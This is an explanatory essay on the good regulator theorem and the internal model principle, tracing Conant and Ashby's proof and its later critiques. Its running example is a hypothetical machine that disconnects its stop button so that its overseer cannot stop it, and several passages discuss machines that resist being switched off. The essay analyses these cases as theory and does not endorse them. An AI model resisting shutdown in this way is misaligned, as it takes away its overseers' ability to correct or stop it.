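# The good regulator theorem and whether resisting interference requires modeling the interferer

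## Regulators, disturbances and the question of the interferer

The good regulator theorem is a result in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby stated and proved it in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970), and most people know it only by that title. A regulator is the part of a setup that keeps some outcome steady or within a wanted range. Thermostats, autopilots and the reflexes that keep an animal's blood warm are all regulators. The paper has become a classic of its field, and the collection *Foundational Papers in Complexity Science* includes a long modern commentary on it, James Crutchfield's *Requisite Complexity*.

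The theorem bears on whether a machine that keeps bringing about the same outcome, whatever people do to prevent it, must contain a model of those people. A model here means some internal representation of what they will do or what they are after. Such a machine looks like a very good regulator, and the people who interfere look like part of the system it regulates. The theorem's title then implies that the machine must be a model of them.

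If resisting interference required modeling the interferer, an AI system that reliably countered its overseers (the people with authority to correct it, interrupt it or shut it down) would have to contain a model of them, and an inspector could in principle look for it. But the proof of the good regulator theorem supports much less than the paper's title suggests, and apparent counterexamples are easy to find. As Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) write in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, researchers in artificial life have built many systems that perform tasks "with apparently no model in sight". Whether the system needs a model of its overseers depends largely on what it regulates and what counts as a model. It also depends on the overseers, who may be easy to predict or may change their approach when the last one fails.

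### The hunter and the pheasant

Conant and Ashby took their account of regulation from Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950). The account has five parts, which they illustrate with a hunter firing at a passing pheasant.

- D, the disturbances, are whatever tends to push the outcome away from where the regulator keeps it. The bird comes at one angle or another, the wind and the light vary, and the hunter may be standing well or badly at that moment.
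- S, the system, is what the regulator acts against or upon. Here it is the dynamics of bird and gun, leaving out whatever goes on in the hunter's brain.
- R, the regulator, consists of the variables in the hunter's brain.
- Z is the set of possible outcomes, hits and misses alike.
- G is the part of Z that counts as good, namely the shots that hit the bird.

Three mappings connect these parts. A disturbance *d* produces a state of the system, φ(*d*), and a response from the regulator, ρ(*d*). The state and response together determine the outcome, ψ(ρ(*d*), φ(*d*)). R is a good regulator if that outcome lies in G for every disturbance in D. The mappings need not be linear or continuous, and the outcomes need not be numbers.

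The scheme divides things by function rather than by physical object, so the gun belongs to the system even though the hunter is holding it. Ashby (1956) had already warned in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* that a provisional boundary may need to move on second thoughts. The pheasant falls on both sides of a boundary, because its angle of approach is a disturbance while its motion belongs to the system. The scheme does not represent the pheasant's preference not to be shot.

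An interferer, meaning an agent who causes a disturbance on purpose, can also be placed in either D or S. If she acts once and the machine has to cope, her act is a value of D. If she watches the machine and answers its moves, it makes more sense to count her as part of S.

Conant and Ashby call the system the regulator's "opponent". Conant (1969), in *The Information Transfer Required in Regulatory Processes*, had used the word the year before. It might seem to settle the question about people, since a sensible player studies his opponent. Ashby's earlier book gives reason to read less into it. There he introduces regulation as a game between R and D, played on a table that both can see:

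| | R plays α | R plays β | R plays γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| D plays 1 | b | a | c |
| D plays 2 | a | c | b |
| D plays 3 | c | b | a |

D picks a row. R sees the row and then picks a column, and R wins if the letter where they cross is an *a*. R can win every time by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. This rule uses no information about D except its move, so it works equally well whether D is an opponent trying to make R lose or a random process.

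### Regulation by error and by cause

R wins this game because it sees D's move before making its own. Many regulators can't detect a disturbance before it affects the outcome. Ashby's example is a water bath with a thermostat. Someone may be crossing the laboratory with a cold flask to put in the water, but the thermostat gets no information about the flask until the water has begun to cool, and the heater comes on only then. In this kind of regulation, called error-controlled, the regulator responds to a deviation in the outcome it is supposed to hold steady.

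A cause-controlled regulator gets its information from the disturbance itself. Conant and Ashby give the example of a cow. When the cow's blood cools, a center in its brain works like a thermostat and makes the muscles and liver generate more heat. But if a stream of ice-cold air is driven past the cow, a sensitive temperature recorder in its brain shows a rise with no fall before it, because the nervous system senses the cold air at the skin and acts before the blood can cool. The error-controlled reflex, which responds to cooled blood, serves only as a reserve.

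Conant and Ashby call error control "a primitive and demonstrably inferior method" because an error-controlled regulator learns about disturbances through their effect on the outcome. If it holds the outcome constant, the outcome no longer varies with the disturbances, and the regulator loses its source of information about them. Ashby therefore says that its success "can at best be partial", whereas a regulator that senses the disturbances directly can in principle be perfect. Conant adds that error-controlled regulators work by exploiting constraints in the sequence of disturbances. A thermostat can keep up with a slow draught, for example, because the cold in one minute is a fair guide to the cold in the next.

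The best that error control could achieve is inferior to the best that cause control could, but "inferior" is too harsh a verdict on actual regulators. Ashby had been more generous in 1956. He wrote that small errors supply the information that prevents large ones where the outcome can drift a little without disaster, and that this is enough for a great many purposes. Error control also has an important advantage when the disturbance is a person, because it does not need to detect the cause. The thermostat makes the same response to a cold flask or an open door, and would make it to a cause its designer never thought of, as long as the water cools. A cause-controlled regulator needs a channel from each cause whose effects it is to prevent. The cow's skin registers cold air, but it would not help against a drug that lowered the animal's temperature from within.

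### Entropy, information and success

To compare regulators one needs a measure of how much variation they let through. The theorem uses entropy, which measures in bits how spread out a variable's probabilities are:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, since one can usually guess the result. A coin with two heads has an entropy of zero.

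A related quantity, mutual information, measures how many bits knowing one variable removes from the uncertainty about another. Suppose a friend looks at a fair coin and reports how it fell, but is wrong one time in a hundred. The uncertainty is 1 bit before the report and averages 0.081 bits after it, so the report carries 0.919 bits about the coin. Ashby takes these figures from Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who worked them out for a noisy telegraph line. An error rate of one per cent removes about eight per cent of the information. The proportion of correct reports is a poor measure of information, because a friend who never looked and tossed a second coin to decide what to say would still be right half the time, though the report would carry no information about the first coin.

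Ashby uses this idea to describe what good regulation looks like from outside, imagining a choice between two water baths. He tests each for a day against similar disturbances, looks at the temperature records, and buys the one whose record gives him no information about the disturbances. Similarly, a person in a well air-conditioned room with the blinds drawn cannot tell what the weather is like. A good regulator therefore keeps the mutual information between disturbance and outcome low.

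This leaves open how much information the regulator itself takes in. Ashby gives two extremes. A tortoise's shell passively reduces bites and blows to negligible disturbances of the tissue underneath. A fencer without armor has to gather as much information as he can about his opponent and match each attack with a suitable parry. Both may protect the body equally well from an attacker, but only the fencer needs to observe the attacker. Similarly, a machine behind a locked steel door could be as hard to switch off as one that detects people approaching.

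Conant and Ashby considered three criteria for successful regulation. The first is that every outcome falls in G. The second applies where outcomes are numbers, and requires their root-mean-square (a standard measure of the size of the errors) to be small. They chose the third, that the entropy H(Z) be as small as possible, because entropy applies even when one can only classify outcomes and not measure them, as with the species of fish that a trawler brings up. When a numerical outcome is perfectly constant, the root-mean-square and the entropy are both zero. Entropy also let them state their complaint about error control precisely, as the claim that it can never reduce H(Z) to zero.

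Entropy measures only consistency. Alfred Harwood (2024), in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, repeats an example from Scholten, an earlier writer on the theorem, of a thermostat that brings a room to 350°F (about 177°C) with near certainty. The outcome has very low entropy, so the thermostat counts as a good regulator, even though the heat would kill anyone in the room. In his book, Ashby required a regulator to keep the temperature within close limits and required those limits to be the desired ones. The 1970 definition keeps the first requirement and drops the second, although the paper's scheme still includes the set G.

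This gap is serious for a machine that people are trying to stop. Let Z have two values, running and switched off. H(Z) is zero whether the machine defeats every attempt to switch it off or gives way to every attempt, so both kinds of machine get the same perfect score, and only G distinguishes them. Anyone who argues from the theorem to machines that resist people has to put G back in.

### Four things a regulator might model

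Return to the water bath, and suppose that the person with the cold flask is a technician who wants the water cold, while the controller keeps bringing it back to 37°C. To say that the controller "models the interference" could mean that it holds information about any of four things:

1. **The effect of an interference**, meaning what it does to the outcome. A flask of this size cools the water by so many degrees.
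2. **The routes by which an interference can arrive.** The technician can reach the water from above. She can also switch off the power, or warm the thermometer in her hand so that the heater stays off.
3. **The interferer's policy**, the rule by which she chooses an action from what she has observed. Perhaps she comes at six each evening, reads the display, and adds ice if it shows more than 30°C.
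4. **The interferer's aims and beliefs.** She wants to save electricity, and she thinks that nobody uses the bath overnight.

An ordinary thermostat needs at most the first item. It works as long as heating makes the water warmer, and people disagree about whether even that amounts to a model inside the device. The thermostat handles the flask well but fails against the power switch, which disables the regulator along with the heater. A battery and a locked cover would solve this problem by protecting the machine better, but only the designer would have considered the possible routes of interference.

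The interferer's policy begins to matter when the regulator has to act before the disturbance. Each column of Ashby's table contains exactly one *a*, so if R had to choose its column before D chose a row, it could win only by forecasting the row. Likewise, a bath with a weak heater has to start warming the water at half past five to be ready for the ice at six. The forecast could need little detail, though. "It gets cold at six" would be enough, and would work equally well if the cause were a window that somebody opens on a timer. The forecast would be closer to a model of the technician herself if it included the fact that her action depends on the display.

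Representing the interferer's aims and beliefs helps when her habits no longer predict what she will do. She has only used ice on past evenings, but if the ice keeps failing she may pull the plug. A controller that represented what she wants could prepare for that, while one that had only tallied her visits could not. It is harder to say whether resisting interference ever strictly requires representing her aims and beliefs. A warm bath in the morning does not settle the question, because a controller with any of the four items, or with none of them and a good lock, might produce the same temperature record.

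According to the theorem, a good regulator must be a model of its system. In the laboratory, the system might be the water and the heat flowing in and out of it, or the water and a technician who reads the display and decides what to do next. The five-part scheme permits either choice and gives no rule for deciding between them.

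## What Conant and Ashby proved in 1970

Conant and Ashby take S, R and Z from the five-part scheme as given, along with the mapping ψ from actions and states to outcomes. They add a probability p(s) for each state, its relative frequency. A regulator is a rule p(r|s) that gives the probability of each action r in each state s. The rule and the state frequencies determine how often each outcome occurs, and therefore the entropy H(Z). A regulator is optimal if no other rule makes H(Z) smaller.

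Their theorem concerns the simplest of the optimal regulators, where "simplest" means free of needless randomness. Such a regulator chooses its action by a mapping h from S to R:

r = h(s)

The regulator does the same thing every time the system is in the same state. Its actions are "merely the system's actions as seen through a mapping h", and Conant and Ashby prove that the regulator is a model only in this sense.

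### A machine with a stop button

A small example is enough to follow the whole proof. Suppose a machine has a stop button and an overseer, who counts as part of the system. Each day she presses the button (s1), leaves the machine alone (s2) or cuts the power at the mains (s3). The machine can disconnect the button (r1) or leave it connected (r2). The day ends with the machine running (z1) or stopped (z2).

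| | s1: she presses the button | s2: she leaves the machine alone | s3: she cuts the power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| r1: button disconnected | z1, running | z1, running | z2, stopped |
| r2: button connected | z2, stopped | z1, running | z2, stopped |

The machine's action affects the outcome only in s1, which occurs on 20% of days. Whatever it does, it will be running on the 50% of days when she leaves it alone and stopped on the 30% when she cuts the power.

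| Action in s1 | Probability of running | Probability of stopped | H(Z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always r1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.88 bits |
| Coin toss between r1 and r2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.97 bits |
| Always r2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 bits |

Disconnecting the button gives the lowest entropy, so an optimal regulator does r1 whenever she presses it. Given ψ and the probabilities, no rule can get the entropy below 0.88 bits, because the machine can't affect the outcome on days when she goes to the mains.

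### The proof

Most of the proof establishes a lemma that, in each state, an optimal regulator allows only one outcome. Conant and Ashby prove it by showing that a regulator that allowed more than one could do better.

Take the machine that tosses a coin in s1. It allows two outcomes in that state, and over all days running is ahead of stopped by 0.6 to 0.4. Now let it favor r1 slightly. Some probability, δ, moves from stopped to running, and the split becomes more unequal. Any such increase in imbalance between two outcomes lowers the entropy. If the likelier outcome has probability p and the other has q, the entropy changes with δ at the rate

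dH/dδ = log₂[(q − δ)/(p + δ)]

which is negative for every positive δ, since the fraction is then below one. In the example, raising the chance of r1 from a half to three quarters brings H(Z) from 0.97 down to 0.93 bits, and raising it to certainty brings it to 0.88. The shift leaves the probabilities of all other outcomes alone, so the same step works when there are more than two. A regulator that lets two outcomes occur in one state can therefore always improve, which means that it was not optimal to begin with.

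If the two outcomes start out equally likely, a shift in either direction lowers the entropy. Suppose she leaves the machine alone on 40% of days and cuts the power on another 40%. Tossing a coin in s1 then gives an even split and one bit of entropy, while "always r1" and "always r2" both give 0.97 bits. Both are optimal, though the machine is more often running under one and more often stopped under the other. Conant and Ashby exclude such ties by assuming that all optimal regulators produce the same distribution of outcomes. This assumption shortens the proof, but the lemma holds without it.

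The lemma restricts outcomes but leaves some freedom over actions. In s2 and s3 both actions lead to the same outcome, so the machine could choose between them at random without any loss. The last step of the proof removes this randomness. In each state, one of the actions the regulator sometimes uses there is given probability one, and the others are given zero. The outcomes stay the same, so the regulator is still optimal. Its rule now assigns a single action to each state, which makes it a mapping from S to R, as the theorem claims.

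In the example, the mapping must send s1 to r1 but may send s2 and s3 to either action. That leaves four mappings, which are equally successful and, by this measure, equally simple. One of them sends every state to r1, which describes a machine whose button somebody permanently disconnected at the factory. The machine needs no sensor, yet it achieves the lowest possible entropy and, by the theorem's definition, is a model of its overseer.

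### How the mapping depends on the probabilities

Suppose next that the overseer now leaves the machine alone on 30% of days and cuts the power on 50%, while still pressing the button on 20%. If the machine disconnects the button, it runs on half the days and is stopped on the other half, which gives an entropy of 1.00 bits. If it leaves the button connected, it runs on 30% of days and is stopped on 70%, which gives 0.88 bits. The optimal machine therefore lets her stop it, because being stopped is already the more common outcome and leaving the button connected lowers the entropy by making that outcome more common.

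The machine's best response when she presses the button depends on what she does on the other days, even though the button itself has not changed. If she leaves the machine alone more often than she cuts the power, r1 is best. If she cuts the power more often, r2 is best. Conant and Ashby note that h changes with the probabilities, so a system whose statistics drift slowly needs "a time-varying model". Harwood writes that changing the distribution over S "will not change the properties of a good regulator". This is right if it means that a good regulator is still a function of S, but wrong if it means that the same function remains optimal.

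The proof also compares rules while holding p(s) fixed, so it assumes that the overseer's behavior does not depend on the rule the machine adopts. This is reasonable for weather but much less so for a person. If she discovers that the button is dead, she may switch the machine off at the mains on the days when she would have pressed it. The machine then stops on half of all days, H(Z) is back at 1.00 bits, and disconnecting the button has gained the machine nothing. The theorem still applies if her habits drift slowly, but not if she responds to the machine's rule, unless one redefines S to include how she responds.

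### Good regulators and simplest optimal ones

Conant and Ashby claim in their title that every good regulator is a model, but they prove it only for regulators that are both optimal and free of needless randomness. In their comments on the proof, they concede that some optimal regulators are not models and dismiss these as "all unnecessarily complex". One example is the machine that disconnects the button in s1 and tosses a coin on other days.

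John Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, wrote that the paper may have "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen". Virgo and colleagues say that the paper "doesn't strictly succeed, even in its own terms", since the theorem shows only that some good regulators are models. They credit the observation to Wentworth and, before him, to the mathematician John Baez. Baez had found the paper hard to follow. In a 2016 blog post, which a comment on Wentworth's post quotes, he complained that Conant and Ashby use basic notation in nonstandard ways and never clearly state their hypotheses and conclusion. He then offered a guess at the theorem's core.

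Imran Thobani's *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (2024) states what is left of the theorem. If a system has any good regulator, it has at least one whose action is a deterministic function of S. Thobani also questions whether that regulator should be called the simplest. Conant and Ashby's measure counts only the randomness that remains in R once S is known, but removing noise from a regulator may take more work than leaving it in. The measure also ignores what most engineers would mean by simplicity. In the stop-button example, the constant mapping needs only a cut wire and another of the four mappings has to distinguish a button press from everything else, yet both count as equally simple.

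The restriction to optimal regulators is at least as serious, though it gets less attention. A machine that tosses its coin in s1 scores 0.97 bits, which most people would consider nearly as good as 0.88, but the theorem doesn't apply to it. Few real regulators are exactly optimal. A theorem about real machines would have to allow for some failure, as later work does. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), for example, proves its main result for any agent whose chance of reaching its goals stays above a set fraction of the best achievable.

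### A regulator that sees everything

In the proof, a regulator is a rule p(r|s), so it chooses its action based on the system's state, S. Wentworth points out that this differs from the problem the paper begins with. In Conant and Ashby's first diagram, the disturbance D feeds both the system and the regulator, and the regulator has to act on whatever reaches it from D rather than on S directly.

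Ashby's table game shows how much this assumption matters. R sees D's move before choosing its own, so its winning rule, which is a mapping of the kind in the theorem, can bring H(Z) to zero. If R had to move first and D's three moves were equally likely, each letter would come up a third of the time whatever R did, and H(Z) would be 1.58 bits.

A regulator would ordinarily use a model to infer what it can't observe. For example, a person might predict whether the overseer will press the button today by watching her and remembering what she did last week. Conant and Ashby assume that the regulator has perfect information, so it doesn't need to infer anything. They conclude that the regulator is a model, but their assumption removes the task for which a model would be most useful.

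Writers disagree about whether the theorem covers ordinary feedback at all. Harwood's main illustration is a thermostat that measures fluctuations in the outside temperature. In a comment on Harwood's post, Richard Kennaway objected that a real room thermostat measures the temperature of the room, which is the outcome Z, and has no access to the weather. Kennaway concluded that the theorem does not apply to any control system that senses the variable it controls. Harwood replied that one can draw the feedback loop as a chain of time steps, in which the thermostat reads the temperature at one step and so affects the temperature at the next.

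Kennaway rejected the chain because a thermostat works in continuous time, but even if one accepts the chain, the theorem is hard to apply to a thermostat. At each step the thermostat responds to the last outcome without seeing the system's present state, which the proof assumes it can see. Conant and Ashby say that their theorem applies equally well to error-controlled regulators. Wentworth, answering a question about his post, says that the theorem's content is trivial for feedback control.

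### Constant and identity functions

Thobani's main complaint is about the word "model". His example is a golfer putting on ground that slopes toward the hole from every side. S is the location of the hole, R is the angle of the putter, anywhere from 60 to 120 degrees, and Z is whether the ball goes in. The ball goes in at every angle, so H(Z) is zero and every regulator is optimal. A putter that stays at 63 degrees meets the definition of a model, because its angle is constant and a constant counts as a function of the hole's location. But Thobani sees no interesting sense in which that putter models where the hole is.

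The stop-button machine has a real choice of action, since r1 in s1 gives 0.88 bits and r2 gives 1.00. This makes it a better test of the theorem than the slope, where a defender could object that the slope alone produces the result and nothing is being regulated. The constant regulator makes the better choice without taking any account of what the overseer is doing. The mutual information between its action and her behavior is zero, so an inspector could learn nothing about her by watching the disconnected button.

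The inspector could learn a little from the choice of r1. If the machine is optimal, the person who can cut its power must leave it alone at least as often as she cuts the power, since otherwise r2 would have been better. But that inference also requires the table and the assumption of optimality, and it reveals one fact about her habits over many days. The theorem is about how the regulator's action relates to the state she is in today.

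Wentworth makes the same complaint with the opposite case, a regulator that takes in S and returns it unchanged. This identity function is the perfect regulator in some setups. For example, if the outcome is the difference s − r, copying s holds the outcome at zero, however complicated the process that produced s. A wire can do this copying. Its output carries all the information about S at that moment, but none about how S came about or what it will do next, so Wentworth is right to call this notion of a model "rather silly".

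Some mappings between these extremes look more like models, in which the regulator groups states and responds suitably to each group. The theorem gives no reason to expect this kind in particular. Under the theorem, the action can carry anything from no information about the system to all of it, depending on ψ.

### From "isomorphic" to a mapping

In their abstract, Conant and Ashby claim that a regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be "isomorphic with the system being regulated", which is a stronger claim than their theorem makes. Two structures are isomorphic if their parts correspond one to one in a way that preserves the relations between them. A homomorphism is looser because it lets several parts of one structure correspond to a single part of the other.

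The stop-button example refutes the abstract's claim that the simplest optimal regulator must be isomorphic with the system. The system has three states and the machine has two actions, so no mapping from states to actions can be one-to-one, and none of the four simplest optimal regulators is isomorphic with it.

Conant and Ashby had stricter definitions available. They quote one from Hartmanis and Stearns for machines with inputs, on which one machine is a homomorphism of another only if corresponding inputs take corresponding states to corresponding next states. A regulator that met this condition would follow the system's behavior through time. The relation they settle on is much weaker. In the notation of the five-part scheme, where a disturbance d produces a system state φ(d) and a response ρ(d), it is

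ρ(d) = h(φ(d))

This requires only that the regulator respond in the same way to any two disturbances that put the system in the same state. It places no condition on what the system does next.

In current AI research, "world model" refers to exactly that missing part. Richens and colleagues define a world model as an approximation, with bounded error, of the probability that the environment will move from its present state to a given next state after a given action. The mapping h assigns an action to each state, and one could know h completely without being able to predict anything. The table for ψ in the stop-button example does contain predictions, such as that the machine will stop if she presses a connected button. But Conant and Ashby take ψ as given and do not prove that the regulator contains it.

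These differences matter because people have relied on the stronger reading, including Conant and Ashby themselves. At the end of the paper, they say that designers of regulators must make models and that the brain must model its environment. Thobani collects later examples from psychology, neuroscience and robotics. In one, Seligman, Railton and colleagues cite the theorem as proof that the brain needs a model, meaning a representation that lets it form expectations and simulate possible futures. The theorem's mapping may be constant, so it cannot support this conclusion.

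### What can be said for the theorem

Conant and Ashby are open about their weak definition of "model". Before stating the theorem, they spend several pages on how hard the word is to define. Their examples begin with a tabletop replica of Chartres cathedral at about a hundredth of its size, then move to a relief model of Switzerland with exaggerated heights and a subway map on which only the connections are right. They also mention a working model in which a flow of electrons imitates the movement of groundwater in Arizona. They find no natural boundary at which things stop being models, and they remark that one could make almost any assertion true, including their own title, "simply by adjusting the definitions". Someone who had read this discussion would know which definition the theorem uses, but the title and abstract alone would not make it clear.

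The theorem is also useful regardless of what "model" means. As Conant and Ashby say, it reduces the search for the best regulator to a search among mappings from states to actions. In the stop-button example, a rule consists of three probabilities, one for each state, and each can take any value from zero to one. Only eight of these rules are mappings, so a designer can check them all by hand. In general, the number of mappings is the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states, which grows fast (ten of each gives ten billion) but is finite. The theorem also shows that a regulator never needs to randomize if it can fully observe a system whose statistics are fixed.

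This result is real but small. *Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For*, a post responding to Wentworth's, treats theorems of this type as easy corollaries of a more general fact about information. A reply there, evidently from Wentworth, fully agrees about the original theorem.

One comment on Wentworth's post repeats the complaint that a steady outcome can be a bad one, since a regulator could get lower entropy by letting a city's streets fill with garbage every day than by fighting the garbage and sometimes failing. The stop-button machine behaves the same way when power cuts are common. Wentworth replied that we can choose which variable's entropy to minimize. We can define a new outcome variable that includes a string of random coin flips, with more flips for worse results, so that garbage in the streets adds a lot of entropy and clean streets add little. Minimizing the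 entropy of that variable then favors clean streets. But he conceded that the 1970 proof does not work for this construction, so his reply defends entropy as a measure more than it defends the theorem.

### Wentworth's first repair

Wentworth thinks that Conant and Ashby meant to prove something slightly better, and that two changes are enough to get it. The regulator sees an input X instead of the system's state S, and X determines S exactly. The original argument then shows that the simplest optimal regulator's action is a function of S, even though the regulator never sees S directly.

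Suppose the machine has a camera in the corridor, and the footage always shows enough to tell whether the overseer will press the button, cut the power or stay away. The footage also shows what she is wearing. On days when she stays away, the machine might leave the button connected if her coat is red and disconnect it if her coat is blue. This would do no harm, since both actions lead to the same outcome on those days. But to someone who knows only the state, the machine would appear to choose at random. The last step of the proof removes this variation along with any other needless randomness. The resulting machine responds to the footage only insofar as it bears on what she will do.

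This result is better than the original because the regulator now receives information it can ignore. The regulator can also be described as if it used a model, since it behaves exactly like a machine that works out S from the footage, discards the footage, and chooses its action from S alone.

But the equivalence is behavioral. Wentworth stresses that the regulator need not reconstruct S internally, and the example shows several ways it might not. A machine could hold a long table that lists an action for every possible piece of footage, with no entry for "she will press the button". Another might detect only whether there is a hand on the button, and do r1 if there is and r2 otherwise. It would be optimal without distinguishing the days when she cuts the power from the days when she stays away. The machine with the permanently disconnected button is also optimal, and it doesn't need the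 camera. All three produce the same record of running and stopped days as a machine that does work out what she is going to do, so an observer couldn't tell from the record which machine is in the room.

The assumption that X determines S is still strong. Footage of the overseer walking toward the machine may not show whether she is heading for the button or the mains. For such cases Wentworth replaces minimum entropy with maximum expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The simplest optimal regulator's action is then a function of the posterior, the probabilities of the possible states given the input. Two pieces of footage that produce the same posterior over a button press and a power cut lead to the same action.

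He was not sure whether the same holds for entropy, which is a harder case. With expected utility, one can find the best action for each input separately. In the stop-button example, if the machine scored a point for every day it ended up running, r1 would be the best response to a button press no matter what the overseer did on other days. Entropy depends on the whole distribution of outcomes, so the best response to a button press can change when power cuts become more common. In *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, Harwood (2025) proved a version for regulators that minimize entropy with imperfect knowledge of their environment.

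Neither the change to the regulator's information nor the change to its goal requires it to calculate the posterior. Wentworth had to add a second round of information and a penalty for using memory to get a regulator that must store the posterior.

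## The internal model principle of control theory

Conant and Ashby's model has no dynamics, but the model in control theory does. In *The internal model principle of control theory*, Francis and Wonham (1976) proved that a controller for a linear system, where effects add up, can reliably cancel a whole class of disturbances in the long run, with no remaining error, only if it contains a copy of the dynamics that generate them. "Model" here means a part of the controller that changes over time in the same way as the source of the disturbance.

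In this literature the regulator is the *controller*, the thing it acts on is the *plant*, and the source of the disturbances is the *exosystem*.

### A steady push

A cart stands near a mark on the floor, and x is its distance from the mark in centimeters. Every second a controller moves it by u, and somebody leaning on it moves it by d:

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + d

Suppose the push d is 2 and the controller uses the rule u = −0.5x. The cart drifts until half its distance from the mark equals the push, at x = 4, and stays there. A stronger response reduces this error, since with u = −kx the cart settles at 2/k. But once k reaches 2, the controller overshoots so much that the cart never settles, so no rule of this kind gets the final error down to 1. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, makes the general point that feedback alone can shrink the final error only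 by reacting very strongly to it.

To hold the cart on the mark, the controller has to keep pushing back with −2. But on the mark the error is zero, and a rule that only multiplies the error then gives zero. The −2 has to come from inside the controller. A single memory, w, can supply it:

w(t+1) = w(t) + 0.1x(t)

u(t) = −0.5x(t) − w(t)

| Seconds | x without memory | x with memory | w |
|---|---|---|---|
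| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3.50 | 3.30 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 3.94 | 2.23 | 1.42 |
| 10 | 4.00 | 0.46 | 2.01 |
| 20 | 4.00 | −0.06 | 2.01 |

The cart settles at 0 and the memory at 2. Engineers call this integral control, because w adds up the error over time. *Regulation without calibration* (Sepulchre, Cecconi and colleagues, 2025) describes integral control as the main reason most industrial controllers exist.

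The push obeys the rule d(t+1) = d(t). Once x is zero, the memory obeys the same rule, w(t+1) = w(t), which is the copy that the principle requires. This model is very small, because the memory ends up holding only the size of the push and nothing about who is pushing or why. Two people each pushing with a force of 1 would leave the same value of 2 in the memory, as would a sloping floor that produced the same force.

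Strictly speaking, w holds the command needed to cancel the push. If the cart's motor delivered only half of what the controller commanded, w would settle at 4 even though the push was still 2. Bin, Huang and colleagues (2022) describe the general case the same way in *Internal Models in Control, Bioengineering, and Neuroscience*, saying that the controller contains a model of the input needed to keep the error at zero. If the person walks away, w is still 2 at first, so the controller drives the cart 3.3 cm to the other side of the mark before w returns to zero.

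A controller with a fixed −2 term (u = −0.5x − 2) would also hold the cart on the mark without any memory, but only for that one push and that one motor. If the push rose to 3, the cart would settle 2 cm off the mark, whereas the memory would climb to 3. This is why the theorem is about a class of disturbances, and why Francis and Wonham also required the cancellation to survive changes in the plant.

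### Pushes with a pattern

Now let the person push the cart by 2 one second and pull it back by 2 the next. Without a memory the cart ends up swinging between 1.33 cm on one side of the mark and 1.33 cm on the other. Integral control barely helps, reducing the swing to 1.29 cm, because w can settle on a constant and there is no constant to settle on. What works is a memory that changes sign every second:

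v(t+1) = −v(t) + 0.1x(t)

With u = −0.5x − v, the cart comes to rest on the mark, and v keeps alternating between 2 and −2 in step with the pushes.

Francis and Wonham's result extends this to any source with linear dynamics. *The Algorithmic Regulator* summarizes it this way: a controller needs integrators to handle steady steps and oscillators to handle smooth waves, and if it must hold several outcomes at once, it needs a copy for each. For nonlinear systems, an internal model is not always necessary. Control theorists are still widening the class of disturbances covered, and *Output Regulation of Linear Systems with Non-periodic Non-smooth Exogenous Signals* (2025) deals with ones that never repeat.

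Perfect regulation implies an internal model only under some extra condition. Sontag points out in *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model* that a system whose output is zero for every possible input regulates perfectly and contains no copy of anything. A machine behind a locked steel door is one example. Francis and Wonham rule out such systems by requiring robustness, and Sontag does so by requiring that a sudden change in the input show up in the output, at least briefly.

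### An integrator in a bacterium

Sontag had biology in mind, where a brief response followed by a return to normal is often what an organism needs. The bacterium *Escherichia coli* finds food by chemotaxis, swimming toward higher concentrations of an attractant. When the concentration jumps and then stays constant, the activity of the enzymes that control the cell's motors changes and then returns to its resting level, so the cell stays sensitive to the next change. Biologists often attribute this return to integral feedback, as Dufour, Fu and colleagues (2014) note in *Limits of Feedback Control in Bacterial Chemotaxis*. The integrator is the chemistry that attaches methyl groups to the cell's receptors and removes them, according to *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli*.

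Sontag analyzes a model with two variables, the concentrations of receptors that have bound the attractant and of receptors that have not. Adding the two equations cancels the attractant terms. The total concentration changes at a rate equal to the difference between the receptors' activity and its resting level, so the total serves as w. Nothing in it depends on where the attractant came from.

Cells can also adapt without an obvious feedback loop. *Cumulative dose responses for adapting biological systems* describes feedforward circuits in which a signal promotes a response and, after a delay, inhibits it as well. A minimal version has an input u, an intermediate a and a response y:

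da/dt = u − a

dy/dt = u/a − y

For any constant positive u, the response y returns to 1, even though y has no effect on a. The quantity ln a − y changes at the rate y − 1, so it accumulates the error just as w does. An analyst can therefore find an integrator in the cell, although nothing in the cell need compute that quantity. The mathematics doesn't distinguish this case from the cart, where w is a separate component whose value feeds directly into the next push.

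### Wonham's general version

The 1976 theorem assumes linearity. Wonham's *Towards an Abstract Internal Model Principle* (1976) drops this assumption, and the 2018 version requires only sets and functions. It assumes that time moves in steps and that each state of the whole setup (source, controller and plant) determines the next.

- **Internal stability.** Wherever the setup starts, it ends up in a set of states in which the state of the source fixes the states of the controller and the plant.
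- **Perfect regulation.** Every state in that set is good, which usually means that the error is zero.
- **Error feedback.** While the error is zero, the controller runs on its own, so its next state depends only on its present one.
- **Detectability.** Anyone who watched the controller's states for long enough could work out the state of the source.

Under these assumptions, Wonham shows that each state of the source corresponds to a different state of the controller, and that this correspondence holds as both change over time. In the cart example, w settles at a different value for each size of push.

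To see that the match is one-to-one, suppose two different states of the source corresponded to the same controller state. Since the controller runs on its own, it would pass through the same states from then on in both cases. Nobody could then tell from the controller which state the source had been in, which contradicts detectability.

Most of the conclusion is therefore already in the assumptions. Thobani notes that internal stability supplies the mapping from source to controller and error feedback supplies the controller's independence, so the theorem only has to prove that the mapping is one to one. Wonham's other main result derives error feedback instead of assuming it, starting from the requirement that regulation stay perfect under a rich enough range of changes to the source and the plant.

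Error feedback makes this notion of a model far stronger than Conant and Ashby's 1970 definition. A constant action counts as a model under their definition but fails here if the source has more than one state. Wonham illustrates the stronger notion with Mark Twain, whose teacher on the Mississippi told him to steer by the shape of the river in his head rather than the one before his eyes.

### A spring, a rock and two clocks

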